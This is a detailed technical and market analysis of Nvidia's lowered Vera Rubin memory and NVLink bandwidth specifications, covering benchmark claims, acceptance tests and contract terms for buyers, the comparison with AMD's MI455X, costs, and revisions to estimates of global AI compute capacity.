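|---|---|---|
| Each layer | Partial results, several times per layer | NVLink |
| Experts | Tokens, results and their gradients | NVLink if the experts are in one rack, otherwise both |
| Groups of consecutive layers | Output at the boundary between groups | Either |
| Training data | Gradients, usually once per step | Network between racks, often with NVLink inside them |

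Splitting each layer across GPUs is the most direct use of NVLink. Suppose a dense model has 100 layers, each split across eight GPUs, and processes a batch of 8,192 tokens with 16,384 two-byte values each. Each GPU then has 268 megabytes to send whenever the GPUs combine their partial results. The NVLink switches can add up these results, so each GPU sends its data once and receives the sum once, which takes 0.15 ms at the old speed and 0.18 ms at the new one.

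A common way of splitting the layers requires two such sums per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, or 400 in total. They take 60 ms at the old speed and 72 ms at the new one. The calculations take about 226 ms at half the GPU's FP8 rating. If the sums and calculations don't overlap, the step would take about 4% longer at the new speed.

The time needed to combine gradients can depend on either NVLink or the network between racks. Nvidia describes these exchanges as intense traffic, often with many systems transmitting at once. Suppose each GPU has 20 GB of gradients to combine with those of GPUs holding the same part of the model. If every GPU in a rack holds a different part, all 20 GB must cross the network to other racks. Each GPU's two network adapters together carry 0.2 TB/s in each direction, so this takes at least 100 ms, regardless of NVLink's speed.

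If all 72 GPUs in a rack hold the same weights, they can first combine their gradients over NVLink. Slower NVLink lengthens this step from about 11 ms to 13 ms. Each GPU then sends only 1/72 of the result to other racks, which takes little more than 1 ms. Finally, the GPUs share the final result within the rack, which takes about as long as the first step. The NVLink steps therefore take longer than the network step, even though NVLink has far more bandwidth than the network.

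Training software is designed to hide all these delays by calculating with one part of the batch while it sends another. Suppose 50 ms of NVLink traffic runs alongside 80 ms of calculation. The slower link raises the traffic time to 60 ms, so the step still takes 80 ms. But if the traffic originally took 75 ms, it now takes 90 ms, and the step becomes 12.5% longer. Traffic stays fully hidden only if it previously took no more than five sixths of the calculation time.

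Perfect overlap is also hard to achieve. Some NVLink transfers need the GPU's own processing units to manage them, so a slower transfer keeps those units from other work for longer. And the GPUs can't overlap a transfer with calculations that need its result.

An engineer who has measured communication on Blackwell can use those measurements to estimate the effect on Rubin, but the share of time will change. Compared with the GB200, Rubin calculates 3.5 times as fast in four-bit and eight-bit formats, while its revised NVLink bandwidth is only 1.67 times as high. Calculation time therefore shrinks much more than communication time. With no overlap, and with calculation and NVLink as the only limits, the shares convert like this:

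| NVLink share of step time on GB200 | Share on Rubin at 3.6 TB/s | Extra step time at 3.0 TB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 3.3% |
| 20% | 30% | 6.1% |
| 40% | 54% | 10.8% |

Training in 16-bit formats is less sensitive to slower NVLink, because Rubin's calculating speed there is only about 1.6 times that of the GB200. A 16-bit job that spent 10% of its time on NVLink would take just 1.6% longer than under the original specification.

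## Checking the estimates against measured performance

Nobody has published a test of the same Vera Rubin rack at both 22 and 19.2 TB/s, so no measurement directly confirms the predicted slowdowns. The published benchmarks compare Rubin with Blackwell and show gains of 1.4 to 30 times.

Nvidia maintains that the revision doesn't affect these results. TecStudio quotes an Nvidia representative as saying that third-party benchmarks of AI agents had been available for months and used production specifications. The representative named SemiAnalysis' AgentX and Artificial Analysis' AgentPerf. The benchmarks showed 30 times the performance per watt of the GB300 NVL72, the later of the two Blackwell racks. TecStudio concluded that no result needs revising.

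### What the benchmarks found

The first measured result came in July from CoreWeave, which ran DeepSeek-R1 on a Vera Rubin NVL72 and on the first Blackwell rack, the GB200 NVL72. At the same response speed, the Rubin rack produced 10 times as many tokens per second per megawatt. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Enters The Stage With A Monstrous 10x Uplift* (Mujtaba, 2026) reproduces a slide with the figures, 800,000 for Rubin and 80,000 for Blackwell. Each user received roughly 150 tokens per second, which the article's headline misreports as both systems running at 150 MW.

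Both racks used the NVFP4 format and the same main software techniques, including multi-token prediction and disaggregated serving. In multi-token prediction, the system guesses several tokens ahead and the model checks them in a single pass. Disaggregated serving runs prefill and decode on separate GPUs.

However, CoreWeave's GB200 numbers dated from 2025, and software for that rack had improved a lot since then. Ibarra and colleagues therefore also compared the Rubin result with their own Blackwell measurements from July 2026:

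| Tokens per second per user | Rubin's gain per megawatt over GB200 (2025 software) | Rubin's gain per megawatt over GB300 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 100 | under 3x at low speeds | about 2x |
| 150 | about 10x | between 2x and 4x |
| 200 | about 6x | about 4x |
| 300 | GB200 can't reach this speed | 5.4x |

The entry for GB300 at 150 is an interpolation, since the lead is described as widening from 100 to 200. The right-hand column is the relevant one for a buyer choosing between racks today. Rubin's cost advantage is a little smaller than its power advantage, because a Rubin GPU costs its operator an estimated $3.57 per hour, compared with $2.36 for a GB300 GPU.

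The 30-fold figure comes from AgentX, a test that Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced on 24 August. It replays recorded coding sessions with contexts of up to a million tokens, and more than 95% of KV cache lookups succeed. The subtitle of *AgentX* lists GB300, B200 and AMD's MI355 but not Rubin. Nvidia published the Rubin result the same day in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro, the Rubin NVL72 delivered up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of GB300, at up to 35 times lower cost per token.

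Although the workload came from a third party, Nvidia made the measurement itself, and SemiAnalysis had not yet reviewed it.

A later AgentX result is much lower. On 9 October, the team behind vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, reported that Rubin had 7.8 times the throughput per GPU of GB200 at the same response speed (vLLM, 2026). The team worked with Nvidia and others on Rubin support. The gain per megawatt would be smaller still, because a Rubin GPU draws more power. Different serving software or a different response speed could explain much of the gap between the two results, but a buyer shouldn't treat a 30-fold gain as typical of AgentX.

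AgentPerf is harder to assess because neither *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) nor the statement TecStudio relayed gives a number for it. Koparkar only lists it among the independent benchmarks that Rubin leads.

MLPerf, a family of benchmarks from the industry consortium MLCommons, has stricter rules. *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (Schilling, 2026) reports that Rubin first appeared in the September inference round. vLLM reports that Rubin achieved a gain of up to 3.7 times over GB300 in MLPerf on a model that handles images and text.

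In November, Rubin also appeared in MLPerf Training, which measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. Nvidia (2026) reports these gains per GPU over GB300:

| Training benchmark | GPUs | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, 671 billion weights | 1,024 | 2x |
| gpt-oss 20B | 64 | 1.6x |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72 | 1.6x |
| Llama 2 70B, fine-tuning | 72 | 1.5x |
| FLUX.1, image generation | 72 | 1.5x |
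| Qwen3.5 397B, reinforcement learning | 64 | 1.4x |
| DLRMv4, recommendations | 128 | 1.4x |

DeepSeek-V3 took 4.14 minutes on Rubin and 8.03 on GB300. That 1.94-fold speedup exceeds the 1.67-fold increase in NVLink bandwidth, so NVLink bandwidth alone can't have determined the speed of both systems. Nvidia also emphasizes that scaling from 256 to 1,024 Rubin GPUs was about 97% efficient. This is good evidence about the network between racks but weak evidence about NVLink, because even the smaller run spanned several racks.

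### How a 2.4-fold gain becomes tenfold

A Rubin GPU has 19.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth, 2.4 times the 8 TB/s of a Blackwell GPU. The much larger performance multiples come mainly from the choice of response speed at which the two racks are compared.

Any system can produce more tokens overall by using a larger batch, but each user then waits longer for the next token. Engineers plot the best combinations of total output and speed per user as a curve, which Nvidia calls a Pareto curve. As a system approaches its maximum speed per user, its batch becomes very small, and a faster system's lead in total output at that speed becomes very large.

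In the earlier example of a trillion-weight model on eight GPUs, each GPU reads 62.5 GB of weights per step. Each step can take no more than 10 ms if every user is to get 100 tokens per second. A Blackwell GPU can read 80 GB in that time, which leaves 17.5 GB for reading the users' caches. A Rubin GPU can read 192 GB, which leaves 129.5 GB. If all caches are the same size, Rubin can serve 7.4 times as many users with 2.4 times the bandwidth.

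| Tokens per second per user | Cache read per step, Blackwell | Rubin at 22 TB/s | Rubin at 19.2 TB/s | Rubin's gain at 19.2 TB/s | Output lost to the revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 37.5 GB | 212.5 GB | 177.5 GB | 4.7x | 16% |
| 100 | 17.5 GB | 157.5 GB | 129.5 GB | 7.4x | 18% |
| 120 | 4.2 GB | 120.8 GB | 97.5 GB | 23x | 19% |
| 150 | none | 84.2 GB | 65.5 GB | Blackwell can't reach this speed | 22% |

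The example leaves out communication, fixed delays and multi-token prediction. An operator could also reach higher speeds on Blackwell by spreading the weights over more GPUs. But the example reproduces the pattern that Ibarra and colleagues found, in which Rubin's lead reached 5.4 times when GB300 was running at its last barely usable point.

The last column also changes the decode estimate. The 12.7% loss assumes that the operator keeps the same batch size and lets each user wait longer. An operator who has promised a certain speed must serve fewer users instead, and loses more than 12.7%.

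MLPerf Endpoints, another November benchmark, sends coding and business tasks to a running service. The median context grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. Nvidia (2026) compares the racks running Kimi K3 at an average of at least 50 tokens per second per user. MLCommons has verified the GB300 result, but the Rubin result is provisional.

| | Vera Rubin NVL72 | GB300 NVL72 |
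|---|---|---|
| GPUs used | 32 | 48 |
| Simultaneous requests | 1,024 | 48 |
| Tokens per second per user | 50.4 | 56.2 |
| Total tokens per second | 41,414 | 2,210 |
| Power | 100.9 kW | 60 kW |
| Tokens per second per kW | 410 | 37 |
| Tokens per second per GPU | 1,294 | 46 |

The GB300 system was handling one request per GPU, and the Rubin system was handling 32. The GB300 was so close to the end of its curve that it was reading a very large model's weights to serve very few users. A lower minimum speed would probably have let it use larger batches and narrowed the gap.

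Rubin's gain is 11 times per kilowatt but 28 times per GPU, so the multiple depends heavily on the unit. The entries use 3.2 kW for each Rubin GPU and 1.25 kW for each GB300 GPU. The GB300 figure looks low, since the most powerful Blackwell GPUs can draw 1.4 kW on their own. A higher figure would increase Rubin's advantage per kilowatt.

CoreWeave used NVFP4 on both racks, so none of Rubin's gain came from switching to a shorter number format. Rubin does calculate faster in NVFP4, at 3.5 times GB200's speed if both ratings are dense. vLLM gives a ratio of 5, which matches Rubin's sparse rating divided by GB200's dense one. The extra computing power helps with prefill and with checking several predicted tokens at once.

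The number of GPUs in the rack doesn't explain the gain either, because GB200 and GB300 racks also connect 72 GPUs through NVLink. Rubin's faster, lower-latency NVLink may still help when the model spreads its experts across the rack.

Software has a larger effect. For AgentX, Nvidia sent each request to the GPUs already holding its cache and combined calculation and communication into single operations. GB300 can use many of the same techniques, so the comparison is fair only if engineers have tuned both racks equally well. vLLM's engineers also rearranged the experts' weights so that each part of a Rubin GPU reads from the nearest memory, which should help a program get closer to the rated bandwidth.

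Power management can raise the multiple further. Nvidia says its DSX MaxLPS software lets operators fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same power budget. Buyers need to know whether a quoted gain per megawatt includes the software's effect, since that could be larger than the effect of the revision.

### Whether the racks ran at production speeds

Nvidia's claim is plausible, but little published evidence supports it, especially for the summer tests. CoreWeave used a pre-production Dell rack. CoreWeave's post gives no memory speed and lists the NVLink bandwidth as 260 TB/s, the total before the reduction.

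That number is weak evidence against Nvidia, because writers often copy specifications without measuring them. The AI-generated summary above Nvidia's MLPerf Training post still listed NVLink bandwidth as 3.6 TB/s per GPU on 16 November, weeks after the press had reported the lower figure. Nvidia's August post on AgentX gives neither the memory nor the interconnect bandwidth.

vLLM's October post is the clearest match. It lists Rubin's advantage over GB200 as about 2.4 times for memory and 1.7 times for NVLink, which correspond to 19.2 and 3.0 TB/s. The old specifications would have given 2.75 and 2 times. Since the post cites Nvidia's specification page, Nvidia had probably changed that page by 9 October, more than two weeks before the first press report. This fits Nexithon Technologies' claim that the edit took place in September.

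In November, ServerNews, citing ServeTheHome, described the final specifications as newly approved. If Nvidia chose the speeds that late, benchmarks from July and August could hardly have used them on purpose. But Windows Report wrote that early shipments were already expected to run at about 20 TB/s, so Nvidia may well have run its racks at the lower speed long before publishing it.

If Nvidia is wrong about CoreWeave's rack, correcting the error would only reduce a gain of 10 times to about 8. In the worked example, memory at 22 TB/s would have raised output at 150 tokens per second by 29% compared with 19.2 TB/s. The choice of baseline matters much more, since replacing the 2025 GB200 results with current GB300 ones cuts the gain by more than half.

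The November MLPerf results most likely reflect production speeds, because volume shipments had begun by then. A log of the memory clock and NVLink speeds from each test would show whether they do.

### Projections that used the old figures

Even if every benchmark ran at production speed, Nvidia's projections would still need recalculating after a change in the specifications they were based on. Measured results already reflect the speed of the hardware tested.

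Nvidia promised 10 times Blackwell's throughput per megawatt before anyone had published a Rubin measurement. It used the figure in an early post that discussed Rubin as a future product ("looking ahead"), and on 31 May it promised 10 times the agent throughput. CoreWeave's 10-fold result matched the promise, but only near the most favorable point on the curve.

Nvidia's June datasheet makes several such claims alongside the old bandwidths:

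- The NVL72 produces up to 10 times as many tokens per megawatt as GB200 on Kimi K2-Thinking, at a tenth of the cost per token.
- The NVL72 needs a quarter as many GPUs as GB200 to train a model with 10 trillion weights on 100 trillion tokens in a month.
- The eight-GPU HGX Rubin NVL8 produces 10 times as many tokens as the HGX B200, and needs a quarter as many GPUs to train DeepSeek-R1.
- The four-GPU NVL4 runs scientific simulations up to 4 times as fast as the older Grace Hopper, and AI inference up to 8 times as fast.

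The datasheet labels all of these as projected except the first. That one must have been either a projection or an unpublished internal test, because CoreWeave described its July result as the first measured performance from Rubin hardware.

The datasheet doesn't include the calculations, so readers can't tell exactly how each claim depends on the per-GPU figures of 22 TB/s for memory and 3.6 TB/s for NVLink. The connection is clearest for the NVL8, whose 10-fold gain Nvidia attributes partly to 176 TB/s of memory bandwidth and 28.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth. If the server's output fell by 27%, as in the earlier example with full memory, the gain would be about 7-fold.

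The training claim also looks optimistic because no published Rubin training result yet comes close to the projected 4-fold gain per GPU. The best MLPerf result is a 2-fold gain, though the two figures aren't directly comparable, since the MLPerf comparison used a faster Blackwell rack as the baseline and a much smaller model.

Nvidia does not appear to have restated any of these projections. In its October statement, the company defended the benchmarks but did not address calculations based on the old specifications.

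### A test for buyers

A buyer can check a delivered system in three steps, starting with the memory. The first test copies a block of data much larger than the on-chip cache within one GPU's memory. Copying 48 GB moves 96 GB, because the GPU reads and writes every byte, so it takes at least 5 ms at 19.2 TB/s. Counting only the 48 GB would halve the calculated bandwidth.

The buyer and seller should agree beforehand on a minimum share of the rated bandwidth. They could set it by running the same test on Blackwell. If Blackwell achieves 92% of its rated bandwidth, the same share on an NVL72 would be about 17.7 TB/s per GPU, though faster memory often achieves a somewhat lower share. An NVL8 needs a lower threshold in TB/s because its rated bandwidth is 16 to 17 TB/s per GPU.

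The test should cover every GPU and run long enough for the system to reach its normal operating temperature. Running it at both the 1,800-watt and 2,300-watt settings would show whether heat slows the memory. The slowest GPU matters most because it can delay the others.

The next test measures NVLink bandwidth. When one GPU sends a large block of data to another, the rate should approach 1.5 TB/s, so sending 15 GB takes at least 10 ms. When both send at once, the total should approach 3.0 TB/s. The buyer should then have all 72 GPUs exchange data with each other at the same time, as a mixture-of-experts model does, because a rack can pass the two-GPU test and still slow down under that load. A separate test with small messages would measure latency.

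Finally, the buyer should run its own model on recorded requests, with realistic context lengths and pauses for tool calls. It should add simultaneous users until the service misses a fixed target, for example 50 tokens per second for 95% of users and a first token within five seconds. An average would hide the users who wait longest. The buyer should record total tokens per second, rack power and software versions.

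The buyer should repeat this at a second, higher speed, where a memory shortfall reduces output the most. Any comparison with Blackwell needs current software and the same number format on both systems, as well as a check that the answers are still good. MLPerf Endpoints checks answers by comparing the model's tool calls with reference values and by separately testing whether the model can solve programming tasks.

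If the memory and NVLink tests meet their thresholds but the model runs slowly, the likely cause is software or the network outside the rack. If either test falls short, the buyer has a hardware problem to raise with the supplier before accepting the system.

Where the driver allows it, repeating the last step with the memory clock lowered by 10% would also measure how much of the run time is limited by memory, which none of the published benchmarks measure. With the batch held constant, purely memory-bound work takes 11% longer at the lower clock. If the run takes only 5.5% longer, memory was the limit for about half of the time.

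## Revising comparisons, purchases and capacity estimates

AMD's Instinct MI455X, the closest competitor to the Rubin GPU, now has 21% more memory bandwidth than Rubin, compared with 6% more than Nvidia's earlier target. A comparison that uses AMD's old figure of 19.6 TB/s wrongly makes the two chips look almost equal.

### Rubin and the MI455X

AMD gave a memory bandwidth of 19.6 TB/s in a June 2025 preview, according to Mujtaba in *AMD's Next-Gen Instinct MI400 Accelerator Doubles The Compute To 40 PFLOPs*. That figure was unchanged in January 2026, when TweakTown reported that Nvidia had raised Rubin's bandwidth to about 22 TB/s to stay ahead. AMD then raised its own figure to 23.3 TB/s, according to its product page, which gives a launch date of 23 July 2026.

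| Per GPU | Rubin, June | Rubin, revised | MI455X | AMD's lead in June terms | AMD's lead now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth | 22 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s | 23.3 TB/s | 6% | 21% |
| Memory capacity | 288 GB | 288 GB | 432 GB | 50% | 50% |
| Scale-up links | 3.6 TB/s | 3.0 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | none | 20% |
| Scale-out network | 0.4 TB/s | 0.45 TB/s | 0.6 TB/s | 50% | 33% |
| 4-bit compute, dense | 35 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS | 40.3 PFLOPS | 15% | 15% |
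| 8-bit compute, dense | 17.5 PFLOPS | 17.5 PFLOPS | 20.1 PFLOPS | 15% | 15% |
| 16-bit compute, dense | 4 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | 5 PFLOPS | 25% | 25% |

The comparison in the four-bit row depends on which Rubin rating is used. AMD lists separate sparse ratings for its 16-bit formats but not for four-bit, so its 40.3 PFLOPS is most likely a dense figure. AMD would be behind if compared with Rubin's sparse rating of 50 PFLOPS.

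AMD's network lead probably hasn't shrunk, despite the smaller gap in the network row. If Nvidia raised its figure by counting the BlueField-4 processor, its GPUs exchange data between racks no faster than before, and AMD still leads by 50%.

Before the revision, AMD claimed 1.5 times Rubin's memory capacity and network bandwidth, and roughly equal compute, memory bandwidth and scale-up bandwidth, according to Jon Peddie Research. That comparison now understates AMD's position on memory bandwidth and scale-up bandwidth.

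AMD gets higher bandwidth than Nvidia from slower memory. Chips and Cheese's *AMD’s Instinct MI455X* describes twelve HBM4 stacks with 2,048 connections each, so 23.3 TB/s requires a pin speed of 7.6 Gb/s. That is below the 8 Gb/s in the HBM4 standard, while Rubin needs almost 9.4 Gb/s. AMD therefore has less reason than Nvidia had to lower its figure later.

The 23.3 TB/s is the specification for AMD's MI455X, which is already shipping in volume. In July, AMD said its Helios rack, which contains 72 of the chips, was in full production and would ship by the end of the third quarter (The Straits Times, *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production*, 2026). On 3 November, AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, told analysts that volume shipments of the MI455X had begun in that quarter. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta,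 Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first Helios racks online.

Still, Nvidia left 22 TB/s on its website long after it announced full production, so buyers should test AMD's figure too. In its white paper, AMD calls its bandwidth a "peak" figure, the most the connections can carry at their rated speed. Nvidia says its system sustains 19.2 TB/s, but that number is also just the number of memory stacks multiplied by the connections per stack and the speed of each connection. Programs will get less than the rated figure on both chips.

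The revision matters more for a service that promises its users a certain speed. In the earlier example, eight GPUs run a trillion-weight model and give every user 100 tokens per second. After reading the weights, an MI455X has time to read 170 GB of caches per step. A Rubin GPU could have read 157 GB under the June specification and can now read about 130 GB. AMD's lead in the number of users served rises from 8% to 32% if both chips achieve the same share of their rated bandwidth.

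That is a big condition. Nexithon Technologies argues that customers buy Nvidia clusters for the 72-GPU NVLink system and for CUDA, Nvidia's programming software, rather than for bandwidth per GPU. The NVLink argument is weak, since Helios also connects 72 GPUs directly to each other. The software argument is stronger, because vLLM's engineers had to rearrange a model's weights to suit Rubin's memory, and AMD's chip will need similar work. Su said AMD was seeing "very strong performance" from the first Helios deployments, but Kovar's account includes no numbers.

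Google's TPU, an AI chip that Google develops with Broadcom, is the other large alternative. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at roughly 800,000 chips, equal in computing power to 2 million of Nvidia's older H100s. Each TPU therefore equals about 2.5 H100s, while a Rubin GPU equals almost nine in 8-bit calculations. These figures cover only computing power, so they don't show how the TPU compares on bandwidth.

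### What the bandwidth costs

The brokerage Bernstein estimates that an NVL72 costs $9.1 million. According to Zafar, it considers a lower estimate of $7.8 million outdated because memory prices have risen. Dividing by 72 times the bandwidth of one GPU, and not by Nvidia's rounded total, gives these costs:

| Planning assumptions | Rack price | Memory bandwidth | Cost per TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
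| Old price, old bandwidth | $7.8 million | 1,584 TB/s | $4,920 |
| New price, old bandwidth | $9.1 million | 1,584 TB/s | $5,740 |
| New price, new bandwidth | $9.1 million | 1,382 TB/s | $6,580 |

A buyer who budgeted with the old price and the old bandwidth now pays 34% more for each unit of memory bandwidth. The higher price accounts for slightly more of that increase than the bandwidth revision does. For NVLink, the revision alone raises the cost of 1 TB/s from about $35,100 to $42,100.

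At $7.94 million, the rack would offer as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the June specification did at $9.1 million. The right discount could be smaller or larger than this $1.16 million, depending on the buyer. A service that spent 60% of its time waiting for memory loses about 8% of its throughput, which corresponds to $730,000 of the rack's price. A buyer whose service is entirely memory-bound would need a discount larger than $1.16 million, because a slower rack costs just as much to house and power. If the rack makes up three quarters of that buyer's total cost, its price would have to fall by 17% to keep the cost per token the same.

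Nvidia's reference design for a 100-megawatt data center has 40,000 Rubin GPUs. Restoring the total memory bandwidth such a site would have had at 22 TB/s per GPU would take about 5,800 more GPUs, or 81 racks. These would cost about $740 million and need almost 15 megawatts more power. Most operators can't simply add that much power, so in practice they would serve fewer users.

Bernstein also expects HBM4 could reach $53 per gigabyte in 2027. At that price, the 20.7 TB in an NVL72 would cost $1.1 million, about 12% of the estimated rack price. Running the memory more slowly doesn't reduce this cost, although stacks that pass testing only at a lower speed may be cheaper.

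Expensive memory raises AMD's costs more than Nvidia's. At $53 per gigabyte, the HBM4 for one MI455X costs about $22,900, compared with $15,300 for a Rubin GPU in the rack. Over 72 GPUs, the difference is about $550,000. But AMD has some room to pass this on to buyers. AMD lists Helios's total memory bandwidth as 1.67 petabytes per second, so Helios offers more bandwidth per dollar than an NVL72 at any price below about $11 million, up from $9.6 million before the revision.

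Halving a rack's CPU memory by using smaller modules would cut the rack's component cost by 8 to 9%, based on GF Securities estimates cited in Zafar's article, although the subheading above them says the saving could be nearly 50%. GF Securities estimates that the change lowers the cost of the CPU memory from $1.2 million to $586,000. It also puts all the memory in an unmodified rack at $2.1 million, or 29% of the cost of components, which implies a total of about $7.2 million. Buyers should also ask before signing whether Nvidia will pass on any of the saving.

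### Choosing between the NVL72 and the NVL8

The NVL8 probably now has one fewer memory stack per GPU than the NVL72, so the choice between them depends more on model size.

A buyer can start by comparing prices. Eight GPUs' share of a $9.1 million rack is $1.01 million, so an NVL8 with seven eighths of the memory would have to cost about $885,000 to offer equal value for memory-bound work. This comparison is rough because the rack's price also covers its Vera CPUs and NVLink switches, but a quotation near $1 million is worth questioning with the seller.

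For very large models, the NVL8 is a much worse deal than its price per GPU suggests. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up about 1,488 GB in a common four-bit format. Under the June specification, an NVL8 would have had 816 GB left for users' KV caches. With seven stacks per GPU, it has 528 GB, or 35% less.

Nine such servers contain 72 GPUs, as many as a rack, but each server needs its own copy of the weights, which leaves 4.8 TB in total for caches. An NVL72 that stores a single copy has 19.2 TB left, about four times as much. In June, the ratio would have been 2.6. The exact ratio will differ in real systems, which also need working memory and often duplicate popular experts. But the rack's advantage for models of this size is large, and the revision increased it.

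Storing the weights in a compact format narrows the gap. At 3.125 bits per weight, Kimi K3 leaves more than 900 GB of memory free on an NVL8, but the format is usable only if the model remains accurate enough.

The NVL8 still makes sense for models that take up a small part of its memory. A model with 100 billion four-bit weights needs 50 GB, so it fits on one GPU, and a company could run eight separate copies without using NVLink. The NVL8 also suits software that requires x86 processors, and buildings that can't power and cool a rack whose GPUs alone can draw 166 kilowatts. The NVL8 has slightly less memory than the HGX B300, so a company replacing an HGX B300 should first check that its largest model and usual number of conversations still fit.

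### What a contract should name

A contract that refers to the seller's "current specifications" gives the buyer little protection, because the seller can quietly edit them, as Nvidia did, according to Amir. The buyer should attach a dated copy of the specifications to the contract and state the important ones as minimums.

The contract should state bandwidth per GPU, because a clause based on Nvidia's rounded rack total could lead to a dispute. The NVLink figure should be 1.5 TB/s in each direction. The contract should also describe the acceptance tests, including the minimum share of the rated speed, the power setting and the duration.

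The clause should define memory capacity as active capacity, the amount that software can use on the delivered machine. This excludes a stack that is in the package but switched off. The clause should also cover the CPU's memory, which, as HardverFokusz noticed, Nvidia now lists as "up to" 1.5 TB.

CPU memory has become more important because coding agents reuse much of the same context from one request to the next. According to Nexithon Technologies, Artificial Analysis, the company behind AgentPerf, found that 97% of the input tokens in an agent's request repeated the previous request. Most of Artificial Analysis's Rubin configurations moved KV caches to CPU memory to avoid recomputing them. A rack with 28 TB of CPU memory instead of 55 TB can hold only about half as many paused conversations in that memory.

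Throughput is the hardest term to write well, because a total means little without a speed for each user. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) gives an example from the MLPerf Endpoints results for the NVL72:

| Simultaneous requests | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second per user | First token arrives within (90% of requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
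| 5 | 804 | 160.9 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 31.9 | 9.2 seconds |

A supplier could meet a contractual requirement of 48,000 tokens per second while one request in ten waits more than nine seconds for its first token. The contract should therefore specify the model, number format, context lengths and number of GPUs, as well as how many simultaneous requests the system must handle at a given speed and first-token time.

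Artificial Analysis builds AgentPerf in this way. The benchmark replays recorded coding sessions and finds how many agents a system can run per megawatt of measured power while meeting set targets for output speed and time to first token. A buyer could do the same with its own sessions. Koparkar's gain of more than 10 times per watt would not work as a contract term, because it is relative to another machine whose performance can change with software.

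The contract should also set a remedy for missing the agreed numbers. A simple one is a credit proportional to the shortfall, so if a $9.1 million rack delivers 95% of the agreed throughput, the buyer receives a $455,000 credit. For a larger shortfall, the buyer should be able to reject the rack. The seller will reasonably want the contract to specify the agreed software versions too, so that it doesn't have to pay for a shortfall caused by the buyer's badly tuned program.

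### How customers and investors reacted

No cloud provider, AI company or investor appears to have commented publicly on the revision. Nexithon Technologies writes that buyers sized their orders using the older figures and that many still quote them, but it doesn't name any. Kovar's account of the 3 November call, held a week after the first press report, doesn't mention the change, though Su could have used it to promote AMD's chip.

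Customers may be concerned despite their silence. Cloud companies had working racks in the summer and could measure the bandwidth themselves, and large buyers usually negotiate in private. They also have few alternatives. SK hynix has said that HBM orders are more than twice the available supply and that its output is effectively sold out through 2029, according to Nexithon Technologies. A customer that cancels an order over a 13% shortfall might wait a long time for a replacement.

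Microsoft and Oracle have both Rubin and Helios racks, so they could move later orders from one to the other. They ordered their first Helios racks before the revision became public, so those orders are not evidence of a reaction to it. A change in order sizes, a price credit or a lower rental price for Rubin would be better evidence.

### Correcting estimates of the world's AI capacity

The Rubin GPU's calculating speed didn't change, so totals that count calculations per second stay the same. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. The research group Epoch AI, which published the estimate, also tracks performance per dollar, with performance measured in bit-operations per second. That measure depends on Rubin's price but not on its bandwidth.

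Estimates of inference capacity can change. Jason Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew almost twice as much as its 8-bit computing power, which grew 2.6 times. The estimate uses an index that Li introduced on 9 November in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026). The index accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as calculating speed, and expresses each chip's performance in GB300 equivalents. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that the index was introduced because inference performance can improve much more than raw computing speed suggests.

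Both bandwidths that Nvidia lowered could therefore affect Rubin's score. Epoch's index appeared two weeks after the first press report of the revision, so it could use either the original or the revised Rubin figures.

The correction hardly affects the 4.6-fold estimate, which covers the year to mid-2026. Nvidia began volume shipments of the NVL72 in October, so early Rubin systems can have made up only a tiny share of the chips in the total. The correction will matter for estimates that cover late 2026 and 2027, and for forecasts based on the 22 TB/s figure.

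To see how large it could be, suppose that all AI chips are either GB300s or Rubins and that capacity depends only on memory bandwidth. A GB300 has 8 TB/s, so a Rubin GPU counts as 2.75 GB300s at 22 TB/s and as 2.4 at 19.2 TB/s. If 10 of every 100 chips are Rubins, the total falls from 117.5 to 114 GB300 equivalents, or by 3%. In general:

correction = Rubin's share of the old capacity total × loss per Rubin GPU

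| Rubin's share of chips | Rubin's share of capacity at 22 TB/s | Correction if work is fully memory-bound | Correction if memory was the limit 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| 10% | 23% | −3.0% | −1.9% |
| 30% | 54% | −6.9% | −4.4% |
| 50% | 73% | −9.3% | −5.9% |

The cases in the lower rows are still far off. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and nearly all of those chips are older than Rubin. Even if a tenth of all chips were Rubins, a 4.6-fold increase would become about 4.5-fold, a change probably smaller than the uncertainty in the number of chips sold.

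The loss per GPU depends on how an index works. If the index requires a minimum speed for each user, the loss can exceed 12.7%, and it was 18% in the example at 100 tokens per second. An index based on benchmarks of production hardware needs no correction. GPUs in NVL8 servers need a separate entry because that server's published memory bandwidth fell by 26%.

Some estimates of inference capacity don't use Rubin's speed. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027 and calculate how many GB300-equivalent GPUs that memory could supply. They conclude that chips produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on today's most capable models. The calculation depends on the quantity of memory, which the revision left unchanged for the NVL72.

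Estimates of the number of GPUs may also need revising, but upward. If Nvidia lowered the pin speed to make more memory stacks usable, it can now build more GPUs. Building about 15% more would offset the loss of total memory bandwidth worldwide. A forecaster who lowers the bandwidth per GPU but keeps an old production forecast could therefore underestimate the total.
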